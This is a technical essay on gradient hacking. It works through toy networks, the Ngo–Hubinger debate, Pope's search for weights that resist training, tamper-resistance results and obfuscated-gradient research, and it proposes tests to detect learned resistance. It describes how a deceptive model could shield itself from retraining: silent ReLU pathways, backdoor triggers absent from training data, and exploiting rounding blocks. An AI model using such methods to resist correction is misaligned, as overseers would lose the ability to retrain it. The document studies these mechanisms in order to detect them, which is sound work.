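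Let θ represent the objective, starting at 0, and let the task loss be 1 − θ. With a learning rate of 0.1, each training step raises θ by 0.1. Suppose a failure adds 10 to the loss whenever θ exceeds 0.25. The third step takes θ from 0.2 to 0.3, and the loss jumps from 0.8 to 10.7. But the slope is −1 on both sides of the threshold, so the next step still raises θ to 0.4.

Ngo (2021), in *Thoughts on gradient hacking*, considers three ways in which a model might fail in response to such a change.

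**The model fails hard above a sharp threshold.** Ngo expects training to cross the threshold, bounce back and cross it again until something else changes. Training bounces back only if the failure gets worse as θ moves further past the threshold. If the failure adds 10·(θ − 0.25) to the loss above the threshold, the total slope there is 9. One step then takes θ from 0.3 back to −0.6, and θ needs nine more steps to reach 0.3 again, so the model has to fail every tenth step.

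If the failure grows gradually with the change, as with a penalty of *k*·θ², the model can only limit the change. With *k* = 2, the total loss is 1 − θ + 2θ², and θ settles at 0.25, where the penalty keeps adding 0.125 to the loss. Training also lowers *k*, because the derivative of the loss with respect to *k* is θ², which is positive. As *k* falls, θ rises.

**The probability of a hard failure grows with the change.** Ngo argues that the rising probability makes no difference until the first failure, because training in reinforcement learning responds to rewards the model receives. After that, training bounces back and forth as it does around a sharp threshold.

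A ReLU network could also use a kink to penalise moving θ in either direction from 0, for instance by adding *k*·|θ| to the loss. If *k* exceeds 1, the penalty's gradient outweighs the task's and keeps θ close to 0. But θ repeatedly overshoots 0, and each overshoot gives *k* a gradient of |θ|, so training lowers *k*. Once *k* drops below 1, the task's gradient is the larger one and moves θ away from 0.

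Whenever the threat works, the model must keep failing, which raises the loss. Ngo expects training to weaken either the model's commitment to the threat or its ability to notice the change. Ngo adds that this might be difficult if the model is intelligent and determined, because many slightly different versions of it could agree to continue. It might also leave itself messages that persist between episodes.

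Hubinger answered that the main concern was a deceptive model with almost perfect loss. Such a model faces no pressure from the task, only random drift and the general tendencies of training, so Hubinger argued that a gradually growing failure would work. The example supports this. Without the task term, the loss is *k*·θ². At θ = 0 the threat adds nothing to the loss, and *k* receives no gradient. If noise moves θ to 0.1, the threat produces a gradient of 0.4 that pushes θ back, while *k* falls by only 0.001.

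Ngo replied that perfect loss seemed unlikely to matter in practice, since advanced systems would train in environments too complex to master and engineers could always set harder tasks. Retraining a model to behave differently also raises its loss, so gradients start changing it again when someone tries to correct it. By November 2022, Hubinger no longer endorsed the original example.

### Five properties of gradient descent

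Conjecture's post attributes these failures to five properties of gradient descent:

- It updates all parameters simultaneously and independently, including the hacker's own.
- It follows the direction of steepest descent, which leaves a hacker no room to trade a higher loss in one place for a lower loss elsewhere.
- It is stateless. A subnetwork cannot earn protection by having lowered the loss in the past or by lowering it later.
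- It is first-order, so it ignores how parameters interact. It will trigger a tripwire and then remove the consequences.
- It is infinitesimal. The update depends on the slope at the current point, and a cliff a short distance away makes no difference.

The last two properties explain why θ passed straight through the threshold in the example. The post contrasts gradient descent with genetic algorithms and some random-sampling methods, which accept changes that lower the loss without finding the best direction. Such methods could keep a subnetwork that does some harm if a larger benefit comes with it.

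Millidge concludes that a differentiably connected hacker cannot shield any part of itself. That is too strong for parameters in general, because under the δ·*u*ᵀ formula, a connected layer stays fixed if its input or error signal is zero. It is closer to the truth for a hacker that influences the output on the training data. Millidge limits the claim to supervised learning in which the model's outputs do not affect its future data, and accepts that a hacker might persist through an entire training run in a very flat region of the loss landscape.

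### Searching for weights that resist training

In *Meta learning to gradient hack*, Pope (2021) used gradient descent to search for a resistant network instead of designing one. The goal was to find starting weights that make the network compute the constant function *f*(*x*) = 1 and keep computing it after someone trains the network to output sin(*x*).

Pope could search this way because a training run is itself a differentiable computation. Each cycle had three steps:

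1. Train the network on the sine function for 70 to 120 steps.
2. Measure how far the trained network is from the constant function.
3. Backpropagate that error through the whole training run to the starting weights, and update them.

The search also penalised starting weights whose output was far from 1 before training. The network had four layers, with ReLU activations and batch normalization, which rescales and shifts each layer's values.

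A network with random starting weights began to bend towards the sine curve within ten steps and matched it well by step 70. After 100,000 cycles of the search, Pope had found starting weights that kept the output flat throughout training, though its height fell from about 1.68 to about 1 over 70 steps.

The training settings explain these numbers. Pope used absolute error as the loss for the sine function, so the gradient on the final bias was exactly 1 while the output was above the whole curve. At a learning rate of 0.01, the bias fell by 0.01 per step, or 0.7 in 70 steps. The search could not protect the bias, so it found a starting height from which training would lower the output to the right place.

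Pope first attributed the resistance to very large weights, some above 100,000. Hubinger suggested longer training. Pope tried 10,000 steps at 10,000 times the learning rate, an optimizer that changes weights in proportion to their size, and a penalty that brought the weights back to a roughly normal size. None of these changes got the network to learn the sine function. Pope then looked at the activations and found that every value entering the final ReLU was negative for every input, so the ReLU produced only zeros and the network output only its final bias.

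This is the protection the δ·*u*ᵀ formula allows. The final layer's input is zero, so its weights get no gradient, though its bias still does. The ReLU's slope is zero for negative values, so no error signal reaches the earlier layers.

Gao had proposed the same explanation in the comments and described how to build it by hand. Setting the scale of a batch normalization layer to 0.00001 and its shift to −0.01 keeps the ReLU off with very small weights, which is why a penalty on large weights does not help. Gao concluded that a ReLU either passes information and lets gradients through or does neither, so a network can protect only the parts it isn't using during training. Gao also expected further training to bring the output to a constant 0. In that case the network would still fail to learn the sine function, but it would lose the function it started with.

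The resistance lies in the weight values, so it counts as learned protection. It also gives behavioural resistance, since the network cannot learn to output anything but a constant, but this makes the network useless for any task that depends on the input. Pope began an experiment with the two functions swapped, in which the network would have had to preserve a sine curve, but reported no result in the discussion.

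Gao noted that sigmoid activations would allow slightly more. A sigmoid levels off near 0 for very negative inputs and near 1 for large positive ones, so it can pass one bit forward with almost no slope. At an input of 10, its value is 0.99995 and its slope is about 0.00005. At an input of 20, single precision rounds the value to exactly 1, and software that computes the slope as value × (1 − value) returns zero. Gao thought this unimportant because networks rarely used sigmoids, though some mixture-of-experts routers now do. The sigmoid would protect only the layers before it, because the weights applied to its output would still have a non-zero input and could learn to ignore the bit.

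### The argument from tamper resistance

Anyone can fine-tune a model with released weights to remove its safeguards, so engineers who release weights have a practical reason to look for networks that resist training. Research on tamper resistance tries to make this fine-tuning harder. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* (2026) argues from the results of that research that current models could not hack their own gradients either.

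The post is about evaluations in which a model might hide a dangerous ability. Evaluators can fine-tune the model on questions with correct answers and then test it on new questions, which should reveal the ability unless the model can interfere with the fine-tuning. Developers of tamper resistance can do everything the model can, and they can also set the weights directly, choose the data and simulate the attack. If they cannot find weights that withstand fine-tuning, a model of roughly human ability that can only control its own activations and outputs should find it even harder to resist.

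The main example is TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance. Like Pope's search, it optimises the weights against simulated training runs. According to the post, several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo its protection. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, measured how long such protection lasts. They fine-tuned models on questions about dangerous biology and counted the steps needed to exceed 60% accuracy:

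| Model | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unprotected | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with TAR | not within 510 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance (filtered pretraining data) | not reported | not reported | not within 510 | 126 |

TAR seems to work at the lowest learning rate, but an attacker who raises the rate needs only a few dozen more steps than with the unprotected model. Every earlier defence in the comparison failed this way at some learning rate.

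The post acknowledges that resistant weights may exist despite these failures. The methods may be poor, and researchers usually apply them after pretraining, whereas a model with its own goals might emerge earlier. Deep Ignorance, which removes dangerous material from the pretraining data, gives protection that lasts longer than TAR's, but the post does not consider missing data a plausible way for a gradient hacker to arise.

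### Resistant weights that gradient descent does not find

Engineers can calculate weights that slow fine-tuning. SpecDef, a method from Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, makes a few weight matrices stretch some directions by a huge factor and adds a layer after each to cancel the effect. The model computes the same function, but the loss now curves so sharply that ordinary learning rates make training diverge. With a factor of 10,000, the model's scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed, but fine-tuning on the biology questions ruined it at every learning rate they tried, usually within about ten steps.

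This does not block the gradient, and an attacker who understands the method can reverse it by merging each stretched matrix with the layer that cancels it. The paper also proves that, more generally, an attacker can reduce the largest stretching factor to its *k*th root by splitting each layer into *k* layers. Replacing each layer with four would reduce a factor of 10,000 to 10. The computation this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

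A gradient hacker would need training to produce such weights. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, tested a simple version of this on a two-layer ReLU network for handwritten digits. They used gradient descent to try to move the weights as far as possible, or make the loss as sharply curved as possible, without changing the network's function. A solution is easy to construct by dividing the first layer's weights by a large number and multiplying the second layer's by the same number. Gradient descent never found a solution that preserved the function, across 29 penalty strengths and three learning rates.

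Sakamoto and colleagues call this approach self-defeating because the defender uses optimization to find weights that resist optimization. The experiment used a small network, and neither distance nor curvature directly measures how hard fine-tuning is. Pope's search measured resistance to training directly and found resistant weights, but only for a constant function.

The same paper considers training a barrier layer whose derivatives vanish or explode. Replacement layers are usually trained to imitate the original's outputs, which tends to produce smooth functions with ordinary derivatives. Sakamoto and colleagues instead changed the architecture, replacing every block of one type in a 0.6-billion-parameter language model with a chain of more than 140 thin layers. The gradient still passes through, but computing it takes much more memory and time. To match the locked model's best loss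 after fine-tuning, an attacker needs at least 6.4 times as much computation as with the original model. The attacker could avoid the extra computation by putting a stop-gradient around the chains, but earlier layers would then receive a distorted gradient. Locking also lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test from 40.3% to 36.8%.

Some measured resistance may come from the way the weights represent a function. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, compared a Deep Ignorance model trained on filtered data with an unfiltered version. They multiplied the weights that produce attention queries by a constant and divided those that produce keys by the same constant. This leaves every attention score, and so the model's function, unchanged. The models then had 293 fine-tuning steps on biology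 questions:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, queries × 8 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, queries ÷ 24 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling the filtered model removed all of its apparent resistance on the training questions and more than half of it on new ones. Rescaling the unfiltered model, which had seen the dangerous material, made it slower to train than the filtered one. These results are averages of three runs, with standard deviations of up to about eight points, so the exact differences are uncertain.

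Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also give a two-weight example of complete resistance. A network computes *a*·*b*·*x* and must learn to output *x*, where *x* is 1 or −1. If *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, it outputs zero, and one step with a learning rate of 1 solves the task. If both weights are 0, it also outputs zero, but both derivatives are zero, so training never changes it. As in Pope's network, this protection requires a pathway that carries no signal. It is also fragile, because if someone sets both weights to 0.01, their product reaches 0.96 after seven training steps.

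Even a large delay to fine-tuning may do little to protect a released model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They consider it unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to matter. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that current safeguards typically fail against the full range of modifications, from fine-tuning to pruning and merging. But a gradient hacker might only need to delay training until an evaluation with a fixed number of steps ends, so defences that fail against a patient attacker could still work in short fine-tuning runs.

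### Pathways that are silent during training

The argument from tamper resistance covers only supervised fine-tuning. In the comments under *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, one reader suggested that a model might use reinforcement learning to reach a state that later fine-tuning does not change. Another argued that removing a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, may require knowing the trigger.

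A backdoor can use the *u* = 0 condition without making the network useless. Suppose a network computes

output = *a*·*x* + *w*·ReLU(*t* − 0.5)

where *t* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. If the training data never contain the trigger, the ReLU always returns zero and *w* receives no gradient. The weight can still change the output by 0.5·*w* when the trigger appears after training. Weight decay would slowly shrink it, and training on examples that contain the trigger would change it like any other weight.

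## What designer-supplied resistance shows, and how to test for it

If a designer puts stop-gradients on both *a* and *b* in the two-parameter network, training on a new target never changes the output. This is almost no evidence that a network could produce such behaviour itself, even though it looks like the behaviour a gradient hacker would need.

### The argument

1. The backward pass returns zero for the blocked parameters at every setting of the weights.
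2. A network with random weights therefore resists training as well as one with carefully chosen weights.
3. The resistance is a property of the code, and the values of the weights do not explain any of it.
4. The gradient-hacking hypothesis is about the weights. It claims that training could find weights that resist further training, and that the model's own computation could keep them in place. An experiment that gives the same result for all weights cannot support either claim.

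Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that training can find resistant weights. The blocked network will resist training whether or not this is true, so after watching it resist, they should still think the chance is 10%.

A stop-gradient also doesn't hold a parameter at a particular value. If someone changes *b* from 0.6 to 0.7 by hand, training leaves it at 0.7, and *a* settles at 2.3 instead of 2.4. The disconnected side layer in Larsen and Kwa's challenge also does not return to its old value after a disturbance.

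Experiments on blocked networks can still test the narrower question of whether the rest of a design would work if something protected its key parts. In the three-parameter version of the EleutherAI design, the malicious subnetwork learned its task once the designer protected the target and the enforcement mechanism. These experiments can't test the harder question of whether a network could protect those parts itself, because the block supplies the protection.

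### Three networks to test

To see what each test can detect, we can apply it to three networks that all fail to learn the target of 3. Each has *x* = 1 and starts with a reported derivative of zero for both parameters:

- sg(*a*) + sg(*b*), with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.6
- round(*a*) + round(*b*), with the same values
- ReLU(*a*) + ReLU(*b*), with *a* = −1 and *b* = −0.6

The third is a small relative of Pope's network and has learned protection, since both ReLUs are off only because both parameters are negative.

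| Test | Stop-gradients | Rounding | Switched-off ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Output stays at 1.6 | Output stays at 2 | Output stays at 0 |
| Random weights, then training | Still resists | Still resists | Learns in three draws out of four |
| Straight-through rule in place of the block | Learns | Learns | No block to replace |
| Finite difference for *b*, small step | −1.4 | 0 | 0 |
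| Training without derivatives | Learns from small changes | Learns only from large changes | Learns only from large changes |

### Random weights and replaced blocks

The most direct test is to replace every weight with a random number and train again. With stop-gradients or rounding, both derivatives are zero for every draw. If we draw the ReLU network's two weights from a bell curve centred on zero, both weights are negative in a quarter of draws, and the network doesn't learn. In the other draws at least one ReLU is on, and the network learns. With ten such weights instead of two, only one draw in 1,024 would resist training.

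The random weights should be about the same size as the originals. If a network stalls because its updates are too small for BF16, it might train normally once refilled with smaller weights, and a number-format problem would then look like learned protection. Shuffling the existing weights within each layer avoids this. If a network still resists after shuffling but learns when refilled with smaller weights, its resistance depends on the size of the weights, not their arrangement.

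If a design includes frozen weights, a refill changes their values but leaves them frozen. In the three-parameter version, suppose we redraw the frozen target *r* as −1 instead of 2. Training still can't change *r*, and it now moves *v* towards −1. The training code made *r* immune, while the malicious task depended on the value the designer chose.

A second test keeps the weights and changes the operation that blocks the gradient. Replacing the stop-gradients with the identity gives the plain network, which learns the target. The rounded network also learns the target when it uses straight-through estimators. The tester should look for a change in the output rather than a perfect fit, because a straight-through gradient can leave the output oscillating, as it did when only *b* was rounded.

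The replacement test should cover only operations that withhold gradients at every setting of the weights, such as stop-gradients, rounding and argmax. It should leave out ReLUs, which withhold gradients only at some settings, even though giving them a derivative of 1 everywhere would make the third network learn too.

### Finite differences

A stop-gradient makes the reported derivative differ from the true one, so we can detect it by measuring the slope directly. For *b* in the first network, we run the network at 0.61 and 0.59 and divide the difference in the loss by the distance between the two points:

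(0.96605 − 0.99405) / 0.02 = −1.4

The backward pass gives 0 although the measured slope is nonzero, so the code is discarding a gradient. For the rounded network, the same measurement gives 0, which agrees with the backward pass. The function is flat over a small step, so detecting the rounding takes a wider one. Between *b* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.8, the loss falls from 2 to 0.5, an average slope of −3.75. The ReLU network also has a slope over a wide enough step, so this measurement does not distinguish the two networks.

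The comparison needs a high-precision number format, because in BF16 adding 0.001 to a weight near 0.6 leaves it unchanged. The measured slope would then be zero, and a stop-gradient would look like a flat function.

In a large network, we can save computation by changing many parameters at once along a random direction and comparing the measured slope with the slope that the reported gradient implies. If we raise and lower *a* and *b* together in the first network, the measured slope is −2.8 and the reported one is 0. Some directions miss the problem. For example, raising *a* while lowering *b* by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, so both slopes are zero. Testing several random directions makes such a miss unlikely.

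### Training without derivatives

Random search does not use the backward pass. It makes a random change to the parameters and keeps the change if the loss falls. In the network with stop-gradients, about half of all small changes lower the loss, so the search reaches the target easily.

In the rounded network, success depends on the size of the proposed changes. The loss falls only if the two rounded values add up to 3, and the smallest change that does this is raising *a* from 1 to 1.5. If the proposed changes have a standard deviation of 0.1, about one in four million succeeds. With a standard deviation of 0.5, about one in nine does.

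The search must change only the parameters suspected of resisting training. If it could also change other trainable parameters, the network might reach the target without a change to *b*.

If random search can train the network, the missing gradient was the obstacle. Failure is harder to interpret because random search is slow in large networks even when nothing is blocked, so the tester should also run it on an unprotected network of the same size. Conjecture's post argues that methods of this kind are easier to hack, so a learned gradient hacker might also survive this test more easily than ordinary training.

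### Parameters and behaviour

The last test compares the network's outputs before and after training, regardless of how its parameters changed. If only *b* has a stop-gradient, training *a* still brings the output to 3, so a researcher who measured only *b* would wrongly report resistance. One reader of Larsen and Kwa's challenge similarly argued that we should define gradient hacking by the function a network computes, because different weights may compute the same function.

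The comparison should cover several inputs and targets, because a network that blocks only some gradient paths can resist some changes but not others. The comparison can also reveal resistance that the tests for blocked gradients would miss, such as under-exploring during reinforcement learning.

### Obfuscated gradients in research on adversarial examples

Researchers who study adversarial examples have also had to tell real resistance from a missing gradient. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. To find one, an attacker usually computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and follows it uphill. If the classifier starts by rounding each pixel, this gradient is zero, an effect called gradient masking. The attack then fails, although altered images that fool the classifier may still exist.

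Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. All nine were said to withstand attackers with full access to the network, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, wrong or unusable. The researchers broke six of these seven completely and the other partially.

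For operations such as rounding and image compression, the attacks used a straight-through estimator, which replaces the operation's derivative in the backward pass with that of the identity or another smooth function. Against some defences, the attacks worked much less well or not at all when the smooth function also replaced the operation in the forward pass. For defences that relied on randomness, the attacks averaged the gradient over many random draws.

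The table compares accuracy under the attacks that the defences' developers had used with accuracy under the new attacks:

| Defence | Developers' attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels encoded as on-off digits | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations such as compression | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| A generative model that cleans the image | 46% | 9% |

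Adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) alone gave 47% accuracy under attack, so adding the on-off encoding had made the network easier to fool. The developers' own results included a warning sign. Adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%, but the developers' attack on the network itself, which should have been stronger, reduced it only to 80%.

The defences counted as completely bypassed include two that kept 5% and 9% accuracy. One of these was a method for detecting adversarial examples, which Athalye and colleagues bypassed with examples made for the undefended classifier. The attack on Defense-GAN, counted as a partial success, worked 45% of the time. The two defences that did not mask gradients both used adversarial training, and the researchers could not reduce the accuracy claimed for either.

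### Learned gradient masking

Athalye and colleagues use "obfuscated gradients" only for masking that follows from a defence's design. They contrast this with networks that learn to mask gradients, which resembles the distinction between designer-supplied and learned protection. Learned masking does occur, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes how a weak form of adversarial training can produce it. If training uses only examples made with a single gradient step, the network can learn weights for which that step points in a direction unhelpful to an attacker.

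This result counts against any claim that ordinary training never produces weights that defeat a gradient-based search. But the masked gradient was with respect to the input image, and the loss directly rewarded the network for defeating the one-step attack. The network learned this masking through the gradient with respect to its weights, so that gradient still worked, and it is the one a gradient hacker would have to interfere with.

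### Later practice

Testing for masked gradients has since become routine. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying at least one attack that needs no gradients and comparing the results for each image. If the gradient-free attack succeeds where a gradient-based one fails, that is strong evidence of masking. They also recommend removing the components meant to provide the defence and attacking what remains. If the network still appears robust, some other component is probably interfering with the attack. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* lists seven such checks, including whether more steps and larger changes to the image make an attack more successful.

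*Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the defended model was about as accurate under a set of attacks that included a gradient-free one as under a purely gradient-based attack. The researchers took this as a sign that their defence did not mask gradients. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) describes a defence that sets some values inside a network to zero. Because this could block gradients, the researchers ran several of the standard checks for masking and found no sign of it.

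The checks do not guarantee a correct result. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 defences they studied, although nearly all the developers had tried attacks tailored to their own defence. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and the researchers conclude that such attacks must be tuned to each defence and cannot be automated.

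One of the 13 shows a limit of finite differences. Its activation function keeps the *k* largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The derivative is 1 for every value it keeps, so the gradient is not zero, and it agrees with a finite difference over a small enough step. But a slightly larger change to the input alters which values are the *k* largest and makes the output jump, so the gradient is a poor guide.

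*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats gradient masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it. Measuring by degree would suit training resistance too, since a block may stop one gradient and only weaken another. A survey, *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), reports that networks with binary weights or activations mask gradients more strongly than ordinary networks, and that the resulting robustness is only apparent.

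One successful attack shows that a classifier is vulnerable, just as one successful training method shows that a network can learn. Showing that a classifier resists attack or that a network resists training in general is harder, because it would require ruling out every reasonable method, including those nobody has tried yet.

### Weak points in real training systems

Blocked gradients occur in real systems, not only in artificial examples. Mixture-of-experts models select experts discretely, reinforcement learning samples tokens, and many training runs round their weights. If a network could use these components to resist training, it would not need to develop its own.

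Beren Millidge, in Conjecture's post, lists four ways in which practical training departs from ideal gradient descent:

- Engineers cap the size of gradients, which limits how far a very large weight can move in proportion to its size.
- Training averages gradients over batches, so effects on different examples can cancel.
- Gradient descent makes slow progress in regions where the loss is very flat or badly curved.
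- Some architectures contain stop-gradients or non-differentiable operations.

Millidge expects that if gradient hackers arose in an architecture with stop-gradients or non-differentiable parts, they would probably form around those components. This suggests where to look for them, but the post gives no example.

The first weak point gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose two successive weights are 1,000 and 0.001, the input is 1 and the target is 2. The output is 1, so the gradient is −0.001 on the first weight and −1,000 on the second. If the code caps the overall size of the gradient at 1 and the learning rate is 0.001, one step changes the first weight by about a billionth and raises the second from 0.001 to 0.002, which brings the output to the target.

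Millidge argues that engineers could detect all of these except cancellation across batches, even without understanding what the network computes. They know in advance where the stop-gradients and non-differentiable operations are, they can record which gradients the code repeatedly clips, and they can measure or approximate the curvature of the loss. Optimizers that correct for curvature would also shorten the time a gradient hacker could survive in a flat region.

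The claim is strongest for explicit stop-gradients, which anyone can find by searching the code, and weaker for numerical effects. Goodfellow notes that numerical errors, such as a saturated sigmoid's gradient rounding to zero, are hard to predict or detect. Engineers also overlook things they could have checked, like the missing master copies that Singh found in robot-control code.

Engineers could catch many of these cases by running the backward pass on a large batch at several random settings of the weights and listing every parameter whose gradient is always exactly zero. They can then make the same list for the trained weights. If a parameter appears only in the second list, its lack of gradient is due at least partly to what the network learned. Engineers also have to compare the stored weights before and after an optimizer step to find lost updates.

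Cancellation across batches is harder to recognise. Engineers could look for weights whose gradients are large on individual examples but average to zero. This would not single out a gradient hacker, because many weights have such gradients in any network that has finished training on data it cannot fit perfectly.

### Learned computation behind an existing block

A network might also combine learned weights with a gradient block supplied by its designer. One reader of Larsen and Kwa's challenge suggested looking for a true gradient hacker that changes attention weights or saturates ReLUs to redirect gradients. If the architecture already contains rounding, blocking gradients requires much less than learning a staircase, because rounding passes a value forward and no derivative back. The weights only have to close any other gradient route to the protected parameter.

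For example, let *b* reach the output along two routes, one rounded and one ordinary:

output = *a* + round(*b*) + *k*·ReLU(*b*)

If *b* is positive, it receives a gradient through the ReLU. If *b* is negative, the ReLU is off and neither *b* nor *k* receives a gradient, but round(*b*) can still affect the output.

Ordinary training can reach this state by accident. If *a* = 1, *b* = 0.05, *k* = 1 and the target is −5, the output is 1.05, so the derivative for *b* is 6.05. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 lowers *b* to −0.555. The ReLU switches off, round(*b*) becomes −1, and no later target can move *b*. Unlike the learned staircase's protection, this protection doesn't weaken with further training, because the only trainable weight on the closed route has an input of zero.

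The tests give this case its own pattern:

| Source of protection | Does resistance survive random weights? | Does it survive replacing the block? |
|---|---|---|
| Designer-supplied | Yes | No |
| Learned with ordinary layers | No | Yes, since there is no block |
| Learned weights behind a designer's block | No | No |

In the example, a random value of *b* is positive half the time, which reopens the route through the ReLU. A straight-through estimator around the rounding also gives *b* a gradient. The protection depends on both the weights and the code, so either change removes it.

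Such a case would be better evidence for gradient hacking than a network with a stop-gradient on every parameter, because training would have found weights that use the block. It would still not show that a network can protect itself in an architecture without blocks, and engineers could remove the protection by changing one backward rule.

The example is also very different from a gradient hacker. The value of *b* when the ReLU switched off was an accident of the first step, and *a* can still compensate for it, so the output reaches any target. A convincing demonstration would need to show that the protected part controls behaviour that the trainable parts cannot undo, and that training moves this behaviour behind the block more often than chance. A researcher could test this by training many networks from random weights with the block and many with a straight-through estimator instead,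 then comparing how well the behaviour survives retraining.

The block also has to stop the gradient that training uses. *Obstacles to gradient hacking* suggested sampled tokens as a ready-made stop-gradient, but they do not block the policy gradient, because it does not pass through them.

### Blocked networks as test cases for detection tools

A network with a known block can still be used to check whether a detection method works. Carlini and colleagues similarly advise researchers to try a new attack on a deliberately insecure classifier first. If the attack fails there, its failure on a real defence is weak evidence that the defence works. Likewise, a tool for finding immune parameters should be able to find *b* in the two-parameter network with a stop-gradient.

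The networks with *q*(*b*) = *b* and *q*(*b*) = sg(*b*) have the same weights and compute the same outputs, so a tool that inspects only weights and activations cannot tell them apart. That failure would not show that the tool would miss learned protection. A tool that searches the code for stop-gradients would easily tell the two networks apart, but it would miss the switched-off ReLUs.

A useful test set would include several sources of protection, such as stop-gradients, rounding, updates lost in BF16, switched-off ReLUs, and rounding combined with a closed route. It should also include networks that train normally, to measure the tool's false alarm rate. Success on this set would show that the tool detects these mechanisms, but a capable model might resist training in a way the set doesn't include.
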